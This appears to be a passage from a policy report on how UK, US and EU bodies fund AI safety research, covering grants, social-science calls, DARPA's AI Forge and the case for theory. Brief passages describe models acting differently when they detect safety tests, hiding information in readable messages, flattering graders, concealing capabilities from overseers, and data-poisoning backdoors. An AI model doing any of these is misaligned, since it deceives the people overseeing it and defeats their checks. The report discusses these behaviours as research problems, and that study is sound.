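Even so, the six awards differ clearly from NSF's, because none went to researchers who promised to keep a robot or vehicle within stated limits. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Van Roy's project as a general model of how a training process can create a misaligned AI system that poses catastrophic risk. An NSF applicant would have had trouble fitting this into a safety plan for a particular machine.

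The ELLIS Institute (2026) project deals with the more immediate problem that a model could behave well when it recognises a safety test but differently in use. Developers can't trust good test results until they know how often this happens. The grant pays for five researchers to work on the problem full-time for two years.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, wants to build an AI system called Scientist AI that is safe by design. The first part of the project concerns how the system learns from the web. An ordinary language model learns to continue text from all kinds of sources, including advertisements, jokes and lies. Scientist AI would also keep track of where a statement came from and how much to trust it.

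Suppose someone who sells a herb writes online that it cures diabetes. Scientist AI would record that the seller made this claim and judge separately whether it is true. AISI says this separation could also reduce the risk that the system picks up bad behaviour from human writing. If the system reads a threat, it should learn that a person made a threat, without becoming more likely to make threats itself.

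The second part divides reasoning between two components. One proposes hypotheses and the other, the verifier, checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero also trains the verifier to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue goals, as possible, because a system without goals has less reason to deceive. This part of LawZero's machine-learning system resembles interactive proofs, an idea from complexity theory that Goldwasser helped to invent, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

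A readable exchange between the two components is useful only if it contains the reasoning that produced the answer. The components might reach an answer for reasons that don't appear in their messages, or learn to hide information in ordinary-looking sentences. AISI asked cryptographers and information theorists about hidden information, so work in those fields could help test LawZero's design. Training a system to have little agency also requires a way to measure agency, and researchers don't agree on one.

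Bengio has a possible conflict of interest, because he advises the fund on its direction and founded one of the organisations that won a grant. Under AISI's application guidance, an independent panel makes the final assessment and the advisers have no vote, but there is no specific rule for bids connected to an adviser.

### An optimiser from physics

Silverstein and Ganguli want to make the result of training easier to predict. Training resembles a ball rolling over a landscape with many valleys. Each position of the ball is one setting of the model's parameters, and the height of the ground is the loss, a measure of the model's error. With most optimisers, the ball loses energy as if to friction and comes to rest in one of the valleys.

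Energy Conserving Descent, the method the team will test, removes the friction. The ball keeps its total energy, so it doesn't come to rest in the first shallow valley it meets. If its motion is chaotic enough, its position after a long time no longer depends on where it started. Researchers can then calculate how likely the ball is to be in any given region.

An example from ordinary mechanics shows how such a calculation works. Let a ball with total energy E move without friction in d dimensions, and let V be the height of the ground, in units of energy. If the ball eventually passes close to every state with energy E, and spends equal time in equal volumes of these states, the chance of finding it near a given point is proportional to E − V raised to the power d/2 − 1. With E = 1 and ten dimensions, this is

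(1 − V)⁴.

The value is 1 where V = 0 and 1/16 where V = 0.5, so the ball is 16 times as likely to be near a given point at the bottom as near a given point halfway up. Energy Conserving Descent uses different equations of motion, which its inventors chose so that the ball spends most of its time where the loss is low.

The team will also try changing the attention blocks of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An attention block compares pieces of text by multiplying lists of numbers, and rotating the lists together leaves the results the same. In physics, a symmetry like this keeps some quantity constant, such as the angular momentum of a planet orbiting its star. A constant quantity would stop the ball from reaching some of the states it should explore. The project's title refers to "symmetry breaking", so the change probably removes this obstacle. AISI says the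 team will check whether the change speeds up training and improves performance.

Predictable training may not lead to aligned models. AISI hopes that the method could steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. But if one model answers honestly, another tells its graders what they want to hear, and the graders never notice the difference, both models have the same loss, and a formula based on loss can't distinguish them. The outcome then depends on how many parameter settings produce each kind of model, and simpler behaviour may well have more of them. The team would need to find a way to make the aligned model more likely, because accurately predicting a bad result would not prevent it.

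### What happened to the second round

In February 2026, AISI and its parent department said a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project*, the programme's home page, saying it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run other academic grant programmes and referred researchers to its grants page. The notice gives no reason for the change.

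Members of AISI's alignment team have founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, originally called Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, Jacob Pfau from the alignment team, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The others come from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. They include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

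The departures may have made a second round harder to run, since the alignment team had run the first, but neither AISI's notice nor Resolution's launch post links the two events. Resolution's founders say they want theorists and experimenters to work closely together in one large organisation, with AI systems doing much of the research. They don't cite any complaint about the fund as a reason for the move. The move matters to the 60 existing projects because AISI had offered them support from the same team.

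Resolution first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that it got $160 million from a single funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, the full grant is worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's fund.

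Resolution's list of research interests is narrower than AISI's agenda. It covers scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory, stable "personas" in models, and ways of estimating, without a full proof, what a model will do. The list has no headings for cognitive science or cryptography, though Resolution says it will change with the research directors it recruits.

Most of the known Alignment Project winners could keep their university posts and test an idea from their own field, whereas Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, which it admits could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. Its grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere, which could support some of the academics who had been waiting for AISI's second round.

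## Where does social science enter government AI safety grants?

Social science has usually entered government AI safety grants through small calls separate from the main alignment funding. The Alignment Project was a partial exception, because its main call included economics and cognitive science, though not law, politics or sociology. ARIA gave those subjects their own call, worth about 6% of Safeguarded AI's budget. AISI funded them alongside engineering in its Systemic Safety Grants. NSF did not ask for them in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

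Social scientists can do three jobs in these programmes. For an AI system that balances a power grid, the first is to decide what the system should be aligned to, including whose supply it cuts first in a shortage. The second is to measure its effects on people, such as whether the engineers who supervise it forget how to run the grid by hand. The third is to design the institutions that govern it, such as a regulator with the power to have it switched off. ARIA paid mainly for work on goals and institutions, and AISI mainly for work on effects.

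### AISI's Systemic Safety Grants

AISI opened the call on 15 October 2024, five months after announcing the programme at a summit in Seoul. Its partners were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports business research. Both belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. UKRI also has a council for economic and social research, but the government did not name it as a partner.

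The fund was worth £8.5 million, according to *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the government's launch announcement. The first phase had £4 million for about 20 projects, with 12-month grants of up to £200,000 each. The government promised the other £4.5 million for later phases but gave no dates.

"Systemic" safety concerned the risks that arise when people use AI, beyond what a model can do by itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the example of a cyber-attack, where testing a model shows whether it could help the attacker, while systemic research examines how vulnerable a power station or hospital is to the attack. AISI wanted to know what could go wrong in schools, hospitals and banks, and said this required knowledge of people and institutions as well as of AI. It also suggested more technical questions, such as how to identify AI agents and log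 what they do.

Researchers in any field could apply through a British university, business, charity or public body. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 did. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, which were assessed by a panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group. AISI then chose 20 winners. The table below sorts them based on their titles and AISI's short summaries.

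| Organisations | Subject | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alan Turing Institute | Disinformation during security incidents | Cognitive science, social science and law |
| Cambridge; Anglia Ruskin | Safe use of AI in the public sector | Cognitive science, social science and law |
| King's College London; Seabot Maritime; Frontier Robotics | Skills for working with AI-controlled machines | Cognitive science, social science and law |
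| Nottingham | Investigating AI incidents and learning from them | Cognitive science, social science and law |
| Queen Mary | AI risks in the workplace | Cognitive science, social science and law |
| Ulster | AI agents in judicial decisions | Cognitive science, social science and law |
| Glasgow; Edinburgh | Risks to society from AI in smart wearables | Cognitive science, social science and law |
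| Oxford | AI agents that operate computers | Empirical machine learning |
| Edinburgh | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Empirical machine learning |
| Oxford; McGill; Mila | AI agents that judge whether information is true | Empirical machine learning |
| Coventry | Synthetic data in self-driving cars | Empirical machine learning |
| Southampton; University College London; Queensland University of Technology | Models that work out where a photograph was taken | Empirical machine learning |
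| Leeds | Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Empirical machine learning |
| King's College London | Cooperation among generative AI agents | Empirical machine learning |
| Oxford | Decision theory for hard choices | Economics and game theory |
| Edinburgh | An AI guide to investment strategies | Not placed |
| East Anglia; Sussex | Resilience and accountability in AI | Not placed |
| Newton's Tree | Oversight of language models in clinics | Not placed |
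| Imperial | Confidential and certified use of AI models | Not placed |
| Health and Safety Executive; Emlyn Square | AI in high-hazard workplaces | Not placed |

Seven awards fall under social science and law, and seven under empirical machine learning, though both counts are rough. The social science and law count falls to five if the Ulster and Glasgow projects are mainly technical. It rises to 11 if the project on photographs and three of the unplaced projects (on accountability, clinics and high-hazard workplaces) rely mainly on social research. The Imperial project is on computer security, which has no group of its own.

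The University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector* is one of the clearly social projects. It studies, by its own description, how local authorities turn ethical concepts into safe uses of AI. Suppose a council buys software to rank requests for housing repairs. Its ethics policy may promise fairness, but a housing officer needs to know what to check before switching the software on, and whom to tell if the rankings look wrong.

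Adel Bibi leads one of the technical projects with two Oxford colleagues. He is a machine-learning researcher in the engineering department, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. His team studies AI agents that work through a computer's operating system, and the project's title mentions definitions of safety, tests and certification. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder might delete the only copy of a contract. A test would measure how often this happens, and a certificate would guarantee a maximum rate under stated conditions.

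Bibi's project is alignment research as this report defines it, because it concerns whether a system does what its user intended. Perhaps five or six of the 20 projects meet that definition, including the three on how AI agents cooperate or compete. Most of the others study how to protect people and institutions once AI is in use.

### ARIA's call for social scientists

ARIA opened its own call on the same day as AISI. The call covered technical area 1.4 (TA1.4) of ARIA's gatekeeper programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA asked for expertise in "the economic, social, legal and political sciences" and offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It judged success by whether a team's work could shape the design and use of Safeguarded AI systems.

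ARIA funded six teams. The table matches each team to the closest of the three problems that ARIA set out for this area in its May 2026 thesis.

| Lead researchers | Project | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markus Brill, University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences | Preferences |
| Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | Public deliberation about specifications | Preferences |
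| Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | Better formal models of society | Preferences |
| Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham; Yang Zhang, CISPA | Checking safety without exposing private information | Trust in proofs |
| Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | AI that follows the law | Accountability |
| Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations | Governance of organisations that develop advanced AI | Accountability |

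### Why a specification needs a voting rule

The preference problem arises before anyone writes a proof. Suppose a gatekeeper for a power grid needs a rule for whether to cut power to factories, cut power to homes, or run dirty backup generators during a shortage. Three groups each rank these options.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | Cut factories | Run generators | Cut homes |
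| Factory owners | Run generators | Cut homes | Cut factories |
| Environmental group | Cut homes | Cut factories | Run generators |

Engineers might try to settle this by majority vote, taking two options at a time. Residents and the environmental group would vote to cut power to factories rather than run generators. Residents and factory owners would vote to run generators rather than cut power to homes. But factory owners and the environmental group would vote to cut power to homes rather than to factories. So whichever option the engineers choose, two of the three groups would prefer another.

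Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore decide the result. If the first vote is between cutting factories and running generators, cutting factories wins and then loses to cutting homes. If the first vote is between running generators and cutting homes, running generators wins and then loses to cutting factories.

Giving points for each place produces a tie, because each option has one first, one second and one third place. Any rule that treats the groups equally and the options equally must also produce a tie. The engineers can't write the specification until someone chooses a way to break the tie, and that choice favours one of the groups.

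The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains for AI researchers. Arrow wanted a method that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too, and the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets these conditions. Designers can avoid dictatorship by letting the group's ranking of A and B depend partly on where people place C, as points systems do.

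Some choices are easier, such as setting numerical limits, for which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests median-based methods. Suppose three groups want to cap the yearly risk of a blackout at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and each prefers caps closer to its own. The median, 0.1%, beats any other cap in a majority vote. The strictest group also gains nothing by demanding 0.0001% instead, because the median stays the same. But a power grid's specification would also cover cost and pollution, and the paper describes choosing the measures and their limits together as an open problem.

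ARIA also wanted ways to find out what risks a society will accept. Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation draw F-N curves, which show how often accidents that kill at least N people happen. Suppose the public accepts one accident every 100 years that kills at least one person. If people judged risk only by multiplying deaths by frequency, they would also accept one accident every 10,000 years that kills at least 100 people. But they may want such a disaster to be much rarer, and researchers have to ask them how much rarer.

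Developers face the same problem as ARIA's gatekeepers when they train chatbots on the judgements of many people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this training as a way of combining preferences and surveys the conditions under which it provably fails. A company that trains a chatbot this way has therefore chosen a rule for settling disagreements between its judges, even if it has never thought about voting theory.

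Brill's grant supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on how a group can give collective consent.

### Proofs that other people can trust

A proof has little practical value if the people who need it won't act on it. Suppose a company sells a grid controller that it has proved safe. The regulator needs to know that the proof is about the installed version, not an earlier one. The company could attach a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the program, and the regulator could recompute it from the installed copy.

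This is harder if the company wants to keep its program secret. ARIA points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Birmingham and CISPA project works on this kind of private checking. It uses computer science methods for an institutional purpose, so even ARIA's social-science call paid for some technical research.

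The third problem ARIA identifies is that institutions that adopt AI could lose the ways people now hold them accountable. For instance, if AI agents make all the decisions at a grid company, there may be no engineer left who can refuse an unsafe order or explain it to an inquiry.

ARIA intended some of this research for the organisation due to receive its £18 million machine-learning award. ARIA hoped the organisation would write the new decision-making rules into its bylaws, and suggested that the social scientists could look for weaknesses in its governance. ARIA cancelled the award in late 2025, about eight months after the social-science teams were due to start. AI companies could still adopt the results voluntarily.

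ARIA had also planned a £1 million second phase to evaluate Safeguarded AI's effects on society, with a call expected around late 2026. In May 2026 it described the part of the programme that includes TA1.4 as fully funded and did not mention a second phase, so its plans for that money are unclear.

### A place in the main call or a smaller one

| Programme | How social science enters | Share of money |
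| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Not requested | None of the known awards |
| Safeguarded AI | Separate call | £3.4 million of £59 million, or 6% (7% with the second phase) |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Shared call with engineering, separate from alignment funding | About 35% of the first phase, if all grants were the same size |
| The Alignment Project | Economics and cognitive science in the main call | Not published |

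A separate call guarantees social scientists some money and shows that the funder wants them, but their work may come too late to affect the design. Safeguarded AI, for example, began in mid-2024, and its social-science teams were not due to start until March 2025. In a shared call, social scientists compete with engineers, and the reviewers may not know their methods. They still won about a third of the Systemic Safety Grants, where an engineering council helped run the review.

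Funders also build whole programmes around social questions, often under the name "responsible AI". In 2023 UKRI launched Responsible AI UK, led by the University of Southampton, with £31 million, about nine times the budget of ARIA's call. Its projects bring lawyers and social scientists together with computer scientists on subjects such as AI in policing and health care. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems took nearly the opposite approach, because no part of the proposal covered who should choose the definition of safety. The UK therefore spends far more on social research about AI than the table shows, but most of that research is not tied to alignment.

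### Did AISI's new name narrow its social research?

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed AISI on 14 February 2025. He said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that AISI's work "won't change". The government also said in the release that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*).

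The institute's stated remit narrowed. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said when he set it up in 2023 that it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted that promise alongside criticism of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) answered that his department was dealing with bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

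AISI's grants changed less than its remit. It announced the Systemic Safety awards under its new name, and the winners still included projects on disinformation, workplaces and the public sector. None of the 20 project titles mentions bias or fairness, but applicants submitted their bids by November 2024, before the renaming, so it can't have influenced what they proposed.

Later funding calls are a better test. AISI opened its Challenge Fund after the renaming, and ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, which had previously had its own programme. The Alignment Project, which opened that summer, included questions about human judgement and incentives, but only where they affect whether AI systems are aligned.

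AISI's funding therefore moved towards alignment and security after February 2025, though it still supported some work on social questions. The renaming may not have caused this, because AISI could have planned the new calls beforehand. It is unclear whether AISI spent the £4.5 million set aside for further systemic research. The renaming probably had little effect on grants for bias research, because AISI had funded little or no such work before.

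### Does social research take money from work on loss of control?

People who want social science in these programmes argue that nobody can judge a system's safety without considering its setting. MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* describes a 2024 conference tutorial that presented AI safety as a social, organisational and political problem as well as a technical one. In its systemic call, reproduced in C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, AISI similarly said that funders must consider a model's abilities together with its effects on people and society.

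Improving an AI system can let more of its dangerous mistakes through if the people checking it come to trust it too much. Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's recommendations to a grid operator is dangerous, and engineers catch 90% of the dangerous ones, so one in 10,000 gets through. The developer then halves the rate of dangerous recommendations to one in 2,000, which would show up as an improvement in a test of the model alone. But the engineers come to trust the system and catch only half of its mistakes, so one in 4,000 now gets through, 2.5 times as many as before.

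The opposing argument is that a broad call draws money away from research on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it. Such a failure could be far worse than the others, and fewer funders pay for work on it. Kyle's letter supports part of this argument, because he left bias to other schemes and warned that serious risks might come from AI models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. The Systemic Safety awards also lend it some support, since about three-quarters of them are not alignment research.

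But the amounts are too small for dilution to matter much. The whole £4 million first phase would have paid for about nine more Alignment Project grants of average size, on top of the 60 that AISI funded, and the money for the seven social-science awards would have paid for three. The argument is also weaker against some kinds of social research than others. Other public bodies already have reasons to fund studies of disinformation or workplace skills. But a gatekeeper can't work until someone decides how its specification should settle a disagreement between, for example, residents and factory owners, and few other public bodies have a reason to fund that work.

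## Which public programmes stayed close to empirical machine learning?

Three public programmes stayed close to empirical machine learning, and in each case the funder wanted something it could use on current models. AISI asked for tools and tests through its Challenge Fund. DARPA, through AI Forge, asks universities to work on problems that AI companies and defence agencies picked. The European Commission has invited bids for tests of particular risks. These cases count against a general claim that governments look beyond machine learning when they fund AI safety. For AISI and DARPA, the evidence covers only what they asked for, because neither had named any winners on its programme page by October 2026.

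### AISI's Challenge Fund

AISI opened the fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after changing its name. The UK government set the budget at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects at the £50,000 to £200,000 AISI offered for each. Researchers at universities and non-profit bodies in any country could apply. Contracts Finder (2025), a government listing site, gave a closing date of 1 August, two days after the Alignment Project opened.

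The table matches the fund's four priority areas, as UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* describes them, to this report's six groups.

| Priority area | Aim | Closest group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Stop people from misusing AI | Empirical machine learning |
| Control | Design and test ways of overseeing AI systems | Empirical machine learning |
| Alignment | Match an AI system's goals and actions to human intentions | Any of the six |
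| Societal resilience | Strengthen society against risks from AI | Cognitive science, social science and law |

A theorist could have applied under alignment or proposed another topic, and the grants were large enough for theoretical work. The harder condition to meet, as in the Alignment Project, was showing a clear path to impact. AISI said that it wanted new tools, evaluations and mitigations, and that it might use the results when it tests models. A researcher with a better way to measure whether a chatbot's safeguards hold could name AISI's own testers as the first users, while a theorist would have had no such obvious user.

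AISI promised Challenge Fund decisions within 12 weeks, so the last ones were due by late October 2025. A later version of AISI's grants page, copied by the grants database Granted AI, lists the fund as closed. It points to example projects for the Systemic Safety Grants but not for the Challenge Fund. Outsiders therefore can't classify the awards, which may include several to theorists, or check whether AISI spent the whole £5 million.

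### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The United States has made a larger commitment to research on current models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA would lead it, working with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration's reason, quoted in Breaking Defense, was that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which it thought made advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

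DARPA and NSF turned the proposal into AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA published in June as 15 "challenges", five for each topic. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) doesn't mention any university researchers at the workshop, although universities will do the research. Companies that build models and agencies that want to use them therefore had the most influence over the questions, and both have practical reasons to ask about the models they already have.

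The right-hand column of the next table is an inference from the wording of the challenges. DARPA didn't list disciplines.

| Topic | What DARPA wants | Openings for other fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Find the causes of a model's decisions, explain failures that build up over many steps, check scientific results produced by AI | Statistics, psychology, natural sciences |
| Control | Make models carry out their operators' intentions, record where each component came from, predict how a system will behave in use | Formal methods, cryptography |
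| Robustness | Resist sabotaged training data and attackers who adapt, protect groups of AI agents and systems that keep learning | Computer security, learning theory, game theory |

DARPA uses "control" more broadly than AISI does. One of its control challenges covers two standard alignment problems: training objectives that fail to capture what people want, and abilities that work in training but fail badly in a new situation. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military use.

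The interpretability challenges show how closely the work is tied to actual models, since they call for tests that require altering one. DARPA complains that many current methods find only correlations. For example, a model might label a vehicle in a photograph as a tank while showing strong internal activity that usually accompanies caterpillar tracks. To test whether that activity produced the label, researchers can suppress it, leave the rest of the model alone and run the photograph again. If the label doesn't change, the activity probably wasn't needed. DARPA wants tests of this kind to work on large models and to predict how a model will behave under stress.

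The challenge on sabotaged training data relies more on theory. An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few files, and DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that data from the whole internet is clean. It suggests methods that verifiably limit how much a few bad files can change a model's behaviour.

One known way to get such a limit is to train many models and take a majority vote. Suppose engineers split the training files among 101 models by a fixed rule, so that each file reaches exactly one model. For a given photograph, 70 models vote "tank" and 31 vote "lorry". An attacker who had slipped in 19 files could have corrupted at most 19 models. If all 19 switched from "tank" to "lorry", the vote would still be 51 to 50 for "tank". The engineers can therefore guarantee that 19 added files would not change this answer, even if they never find them, but they cannot guarantee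 this for 20.

The guarantee is likely to make each model less accurate, because each learns from only about 1% of the data. It is also impractical for frontier models, since nobody would train one 101 times. A team working on DARPA's challenge would need a theorist to find a more practical limit and an experimenter to check that the resulting model was still good enough to use. Learning theory can contribute to AI Forge in this way, but as part of a project on a working model.

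Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the administration's proposal in 2025 but wanted it to cover more topics, such as interactions between AI agents, especially where industry neglects them. DARPA did include a challenge on groups of agents. The agency asks for coordination protocols that work when some participants are untrustworthy and for incentives that resist manipulation, both familiar problems in cryptography and game theory. Psychology plays a smaller role than it did in DARPA's Explainable AI programme.

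### Rules that favour established AI groups

AI Forge's application rules probably narrow the field further. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's platform, states in *About AI Forge* that each university may submit one proposal per round, of at most five pages, on a single challenge. A university with a strong machine-learning laboratory and one interested logician therefore has to choose between them. The logician can join the laboratory's bid, but then the laboratory sets the plan. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), an earlier request for information, also asked universities to describe their past achievements in the three topics, which a department new to AI would not have.

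The pace of the projects favours the same groups. AI Forge's first round capped each budget at $1.5 million for 12 months, with compute paid for separately. NSF's largest grants under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had the same maximum but ran for up to four years. An AI Forge team may therefore have to spend money four times as fast, which is easier for laboratories that already have staff. Teams must also demonstrate their results to the programme's governing council at the end of the year.

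Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. This prevents many foreign academics at American universities from leading projects, whatever their discipline, though they can take other roles if DARPA approves.

By October 2026, DARPA's AI Forge programme had an agenda and many interested universities, but no public record of funded research. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. In late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and in October the programme's own page named no awards.

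The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave AI Forge's funding as $40 million when it announced an agreement with NSF. In the announcement, which the St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, the department did not specify the period the money covers or the split between the two agencies. The full amount would fund 26 projects at the first round's cap.

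DARPA hasn't taken this approach in all its programmes. In February 2026, four months before it published the AI Forge challenges, it invited proposals for CLARA, which, like ANSR, combines machine learning with reasoning by explicit rules. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA officials think systems built mainly on machine learning typically offer weak assurance. CLARA continues the agency's older interest in proof. DARPA apparently sees a use for both kinds of research and runs them as separate programmes with different applicants.

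### Buying a test and funding a question

The European Commission's case is different because it has a law to enforce. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself when it needs to check a developer's compliance or investigate a serious risk. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help its AI Office do this. Five of the six contracts covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents.

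This kind of contract attracts different people from a research grant because the buyer has already chosen the question and the form of the answer. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could help someone shut down a waterworks. The contractor has to build a simulated waterworks, decide what counts as meaningful help, run the model many times and compare its results with a skilled person's. That takes a water engineer, a computer security specialist and someone who knows how to get the best out of a model. Even a deep result from a cryptographer about what no test can detect wouldn't help the regulator decide about this model next month.

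Suppose a research council asks how an overseer could tell that a model is hiding what it can do, but doesn't specify what an answer should look like. A machine-learning researcher might propose an experiment, a cryptographer a proof that some kinds of hiding are undetectable, and an economist a reward scheme that removes the incentive to hide. Comparing such different bids is harder for reviewers than checking whether a contractor can deliver a test, and the funder has no assurance that anyone will produce a usable tool.

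Contracts can still bring in people from outside computing. A test for harmful manipulation, for instance, needs psychologists to measure whether people changed their minds and whether the model used unfair means. Buying tests favours specialists in the area where harm would occur and mostly leaves out theorists, whose results may apply to many risks without settling any one of them.

AI Forge falls between a contract and an open grant. DARPA names the problem and expects a demonstration within a year, but leaves the method to the applicants.

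### The reasons officials give

Officials have mostly justified this work by its urgency. When AISI launched the Challenge Fund, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it would support researchers working on the "most urgent AI risks", according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The UK government added that reducing risks would build public trust and so help businesses to adopt AI. DARPA also expects its research to speed up adoption by companies and federal agencies. A funder that wants people to use AI systems soon has good reason to study the systems they would use.

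Yet less than a year after the Challenge Fund closed, AISI gave nearly the opposite reason for the Alignment Project. When it announced the 60 winners, it warned that methods for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". The two statements are compatible, because a test of a current chatbot's safeguards is useful now even if the next model makes it obsolete, while research meant to last needs to depend less on the details of any one model. An institute that has to do both can reasonably run a fund for each.

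DARPA also argues that companies neglect the problems in AI Forge because solving them would bring no immediate commercial payoff. ARIA, by contrast, had cancelled its machine-learning award because it expected companies to do the work anyway.

ARIA and DARPA could both be right, because they want different things. ARIA wanted AI systems that write good mathematical models and proofs, abilities that companies can sell to many customers. DARPA wants evidence that would satisfy a military certification official, which has a small market. DARPA's argument is weaker for interpretability, since several large AI companies already have research teams working on it. DARPA says it will complement their work, but some of its challenges, such as tracing a decision to its causes inside a model, are close to what those teams do.

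### What AISI does itself

UK AISI employs researchers as well as awarding grants. It says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gives them substantial compute and priority access to leading models. ResearchConnect describes the institute's mission as giving governments an "empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, and found that some models could complete cyber-security tasks that normally require more than ten years of professional experience.

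This in-house work may cost as much as the grants. If each of 100 technical staff costs £150,000 a year including overheads (an assumption, not a published figure), the total is £15 million a year before compute, or £30 million over two years. That is slightly more than the Alignment Project's £27 million. More than half of the combined spending could therefore be on experiments with models, although the Alignment Project alone suggests that the institute has a strong interest in theory.

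The arrangement makes practical sense because AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and a developer will more readily give access to a few government employees than to dozens of universities. A mathematician in another country can work on learning theory without seeing the model. So AISI may fund outside theorists because theory is the easiest work to hand over, even if it considers experiments equally important. The division isn't complete, since AISI's alignment team also planned theoretical work and the Alignment Project also paid for experiments.

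In-house research is also harder for outsiders to judge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that when a company refuses AISI access before a model's release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Grant programmes at least publish their calls for proposals, and they often name the winners.

Neither DARPA nor NSF runs its own laboratories, so their funding calls and awards are a better guide to the research they want than AISI's are.

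## What can theory from other fields offer that experiments on models cannot?

Theory can describe AI systems that nobody can test yet, and it can sometimes show that a method will fail before anyone builds it. Experimenters can only study models that exist, which are mostly weaker than the ones alignment researchers worry about. The case for outside disciplines is best developed for complexity theory, where theorists and experimenters have already corrected each other's work. Economics and cognitive science offer plausible ideas, but it is less clear that these apply to AI.

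### Why tests may stop working

Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of Resolution and formerly AISI's chief scientist, argued for theory in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI risk. He expects models' behaviour to shift as they pass human level, because people will no longer understand the work well enough to correct it. He gave the example of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022, whose good behaviour didn't carry over to a new task. Sparrow had learned not to make racist statements when answering factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

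The interviewer objected that a more capable model would surely understand that the rule covers poems. Irving accepted that better models may generalise better, but he thought AI companies were relying too heavily on this.

A second worry is that people may be unable to grade a model's work well. Pfau says in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that researchers lack good ways to supervise tasks when they have no human answers to train on. Irving compares the problem to training a Go program against one weak opponent. The program learns tricks that beat this opponent but loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model trained to please a grader who can't follow its work may learn what the grader misses.

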